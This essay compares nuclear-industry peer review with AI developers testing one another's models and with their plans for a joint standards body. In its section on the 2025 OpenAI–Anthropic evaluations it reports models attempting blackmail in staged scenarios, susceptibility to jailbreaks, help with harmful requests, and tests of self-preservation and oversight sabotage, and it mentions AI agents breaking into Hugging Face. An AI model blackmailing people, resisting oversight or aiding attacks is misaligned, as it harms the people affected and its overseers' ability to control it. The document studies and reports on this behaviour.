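INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, though nobody can quantify it. The best evidence is Rees's account of specific people changing specific practices after a visit or an embarrassing meeting. The case for WANO is weaker, because Soviet engineers changed the Chernobyl design themselves in the late 1980s and Western governments paid for many later improvements in Eastern Europe.

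### What the visitors missed at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had planned for waves of about six metres. In 2008 its staff had calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres there, but managers asked for further study and left the defences as they were.

TEPCO had belonged to WANO from the beginning. WANO's visitors looked mainly at how people operated a plant and largely took its design for granted, so the height of a sea wall was outside their scope. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that its staff had falsified safety records for years, a habit that peer review is meant to find but that WANO's visitors had failed to expose.

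After the Fukushima accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency planning, some aspects of plant design and the companies' headquarters. The accident also shut down other operators' plants, as they had long feared. By May 2012 Japan had switched off all its reactors, including those at Onagawa. That plant was nearer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its owner had built it on higher ground. Germany closed eight reactors almost immediately and decided to close the rest.

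Visitors from the same industry tend to share its assumptions. For example, an OpenAI engineer who visited Anthropic in the spring of 2026 might have thought it normal to run hacking tests with safeguards turned off.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's standard paid API for developers, and each relaxed some of the external filters on its own models so that the tests could show how the models themselves behaved.

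OpenAI tested whether Claude would follow its developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether jailbreaks worked on it, how often it made up facts, and whether it would scheme or deceive in staged situations. Claude followed its instructions well but was somewhat weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models against jailbreaks. On hard factual questions it often declined to answer, up to 70% of the time in some tests, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

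Anthropic looked for flattery, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and sabotage of human oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried blackmail in artificial scenarios that gave them a motive.

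A company takes a risk when it lets a rival publish results like these, and both companies published findings that were unflattering to themselves. But the comparisons were rough, because each company had developed its tests on its own models. It knew how to get the best out of those and might have misjudged the other's.

The exercise also tested products, while INPO inspects the people who run a plant. In a nuclear-style review, an OpenAI engineer would have sat in while Anthropic decided whether a model was ready.

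Commercial rivalry hindered this cooperation even in 2025. Shortly before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests. That distinction can work while two companies are talking to each other, but someone has to decide which requests are safety tests.

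### The agreement they didn't complete

In 2026, before the summer's accidents, the two companies discussed formalizing the arrangement, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, gives the terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers through the developer API. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

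These terms would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved an unreleased model. The promise about data addressed the fear of copying, but testers who can't keep a rival's answers will find it harder to defend conclusions that the rival disputes.

The companies' lawyers were drafting contracts when the talks ended. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, repeats an earlier summary that says the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's own explanations are guesses, though reasonable ones. A rival that tests a model learns where it fails and could use that knowledge to compete.

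Liability may also have worried the lawyers. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, proposed a similar scheme and said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. That gives the public a good reason to want the warning in writing, though a company's lawyer might prefer not to receive it. INPO dealt with this problem by keeping its reports confidential, but the 2025 exercise was useful to outsiders because the companies published what they found.

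### What the companies already share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses that could make a model's safeguards fail, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and model abilities that could endanger the public.

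This resembles the network that INPO set up to tell every plant about faults found at any one of them. Such a network could have helped at Three Mile Island, where the crew needed to know about a valve that had stuck at a plant in Ohio. But the forum doesn't send inspectors or grade anyone, and outsiders can't see what its members report. Members also can't report what they haven't noticed, and Anthropic didn't find Claude's January 2026 break-in until August.

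### Amodei's call and the standards body

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he thought that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face accident had been its own, which is close to what nuclear operators concluded in 1979.

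He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. (The companies have since argued with evaluators over who controls what the evaluators publish.) Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. The third step, coordination with China and other authoritarian states, would be up to governments.

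The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a standards body before the essay appeared. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release.

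By late September the companies had provisionally named their organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). According to the fullest description, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, which would overlap with CAISI's work.

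The companies are modeling their authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and gets its funding from them. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. It can fine brokers or ban them from the business. The AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight, and Stan notes that they haven't explained what powers their authority would have. A company that disliked the authority's findings could presumably leave.

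The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Officials then told the companies to agree among themselves first.

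Smaller competitors have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them. The current plan leaves Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, so the authority would begin with the three companies that planned it. INPO included every operator from the start, which mattered because an accident at any of them could have closed the industry.

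One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation simply to answer public concern. Comparing the new authority with the forum is a reasonable way to test for this. If the same companies have shared information through the forum since 2025, the authority should be able to do something the forum couldn't, most obviously inspect members' working practices.

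### Which of the nuclear conditions hold for AI

American nuclear operators had several advantages when they founded INPO. The table gives a rough judgment of the extent to which each exists among American AI developers, and between American and Chinese developers.

| Condition | American nuclear operators | American AI developers | American and Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to public anger | Strong | Partial | Weak |
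| Similar equipment | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Little competition on the product | Yes | No | No |
| A regulator in the background | Yes | Partial | Only separate national ones |
| Insurance tied to inspection | Yes | No | No |
| Freedom from competition-law trouble | Mostly | Uncertain | Uncertain |

American politicians tend to blame the AI industry as a whole. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called recent break-ins by AI agents a "warning shot" and urged all the frontier laboratories to work together. But nuclear operators acted after they saw regulators shut down reactors whose operators had done nothing wrong. No accident has yet closed the AI industry or come close to doing so, and in September President Trump was still calling the dangers a hoax.

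Public anger over an AI disaster might even help the developer's rivals across the Pacific. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, Congress would probably ban Chinese models before it restricted American ones, and OpenAI would gain customers. Chernobyl was different because Western voters turned against their own countries' reactors. American and Chinese AI developers would share the consequences only if people blamed the technology more than the company's nationality.

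The condition AI meets most easily is similar equipment. Developers everywhere train similar kinds of models in similar ways, so a method for catching an agent that leaves its test environment would probably be useful in both San Francisco and Hangzhou. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, but that affects the size of their training runs more than the mistakes their engineers can make. WANO worked despite much bigger technical differences among its members.

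Competition on the product is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that inspecting a rival costs a company c and lowers the chance of an accident there by d. An accident would cost the inspecting company L, through new rules and lost public trust, but would also bring it G from customers who leave the rival. On purely commercial grounds, the inspection is worthwhile if:

d × (L − G) > c

When a rival has an accident, a company loses L from the damage to its industry and gains G from customers who switch to it. In 1980 G was close to zero for a nuclear operator, because a household in Ohio couldn't switch to a utility in Georgia. For an AI company G could be large. With invented figures of $10 billion for L and $4 billion for G, an inspection that cuts the risk of a rival's accident by one percentage point is worth up to $60 million to the company. If G is also $10 billion, the inspection is worth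 nothing to the company, no matter how much it cuts the risk.

G is probably large between OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell similar products to the same businesses. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) says their rivalry is intense enough to have sped up the whole AI boom, and The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that OpenAI has taken advantage of Anthropic's hard line on discounts. Neither company sells in China, but both compete with Chinese open-weight models elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments also treat a lead in AI as a source of national power.

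Competition doesn't have to make a company less safe, though. From the late 1990s, many American reactors passed to owners who sold electricity in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared them with reactors that stayed under the old system and found no sign that safety had got worse. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so owners often had a financial reason to run it safely. INPO also kept working, but by then it had had nearly twenty years to establish its habits. AI companies would have to establish theirs while competing fiercely.

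Competition for staff may help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is praising his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles the pressure on executives at INPO's annual meeting. It works best for practices that job applicants can see from outside.

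### Regulators and insurers

No federal agency can close a frontier developer the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), an article by OpenAI's policy chief, points to frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois. At the end of September six AI companies also signed a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That possibility gives companies some reason to take their own standards seriously, but less than nuclear operators have, because the NRC can already close their plants.

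China's regulators have more power over Chinese developers than Washington has over American ones, and no regulator has authority over both. Nuclear regulators also have power only over their own country's plants, but WANO could work alongside them, and an AI equivalent could do the same. Fukushima shows the weakness of this arrangement, since neither WANO nor Japan's regulator had got TEPCO to build a higher seawall.

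Insurance is the condition most clearly missing. Frontier developers have no mutual insurer that bases their premiums on inspection results, and no law makes Google pay for damage by Anthropic's models. In 2025, some ordinary insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from standard business policies. Congress could copy the Price-Anderson Act and make every large developer contribute after a major accident. That would raise L in the formula above and give each company a financial reason to care how its rivals work. Such a law would be hard to apply to a Chinese company, but WANO never had a common insurance pool between East and West.

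### Whether competition law forbids it

American companies that coordinate also risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they would clearly do good.

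Testing a rival's model and telling the rival what failed would probably pass antitrust law's rule of reason. An agreement to develop AI more slowly is legally much riskier, because customers would get worse products than competition would have given them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence because it did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

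There are also good reasons to distrust safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether competitors have agreed to adopt safety measures together or agreed that none of them will go first.

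Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow exemption for some conversations about safety. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and Lehane then told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, comparing this to cooperation among airlines (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). These positions are closer than they sound, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general, while Amodei's legal worry was mainly about limits on the pace of development.

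On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and contains no leaked messages. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are false, but they treat Amodei's remark about needing an exemption as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A cautious lawyer may therefore now advise executives not to raise the question of an exemption.

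The government could remove much of this uncertainty without a new law. An article on the legal site Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance that they will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. However, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". Guidance limited to testing and accident reports would meet part of that objection, because it wouldn't protect agreements about prices or release dates.

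Competition law probably isn't what stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from completing their testing agreement. They had already tested each other's models under the same law in 2025, and no published account gives it as the reason. But competition law is a real obstacle to a joint plan to slow development.

An American company that wanted to exchange inspectors with a Chinese one would face the same law, as well as export controls. It would also have to deal with its own government's accusation, made in September, that six Chinese developers had copied American models. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber threats and biological threats. It would also cover information about attempts by Chinese companies to take American developers' data.
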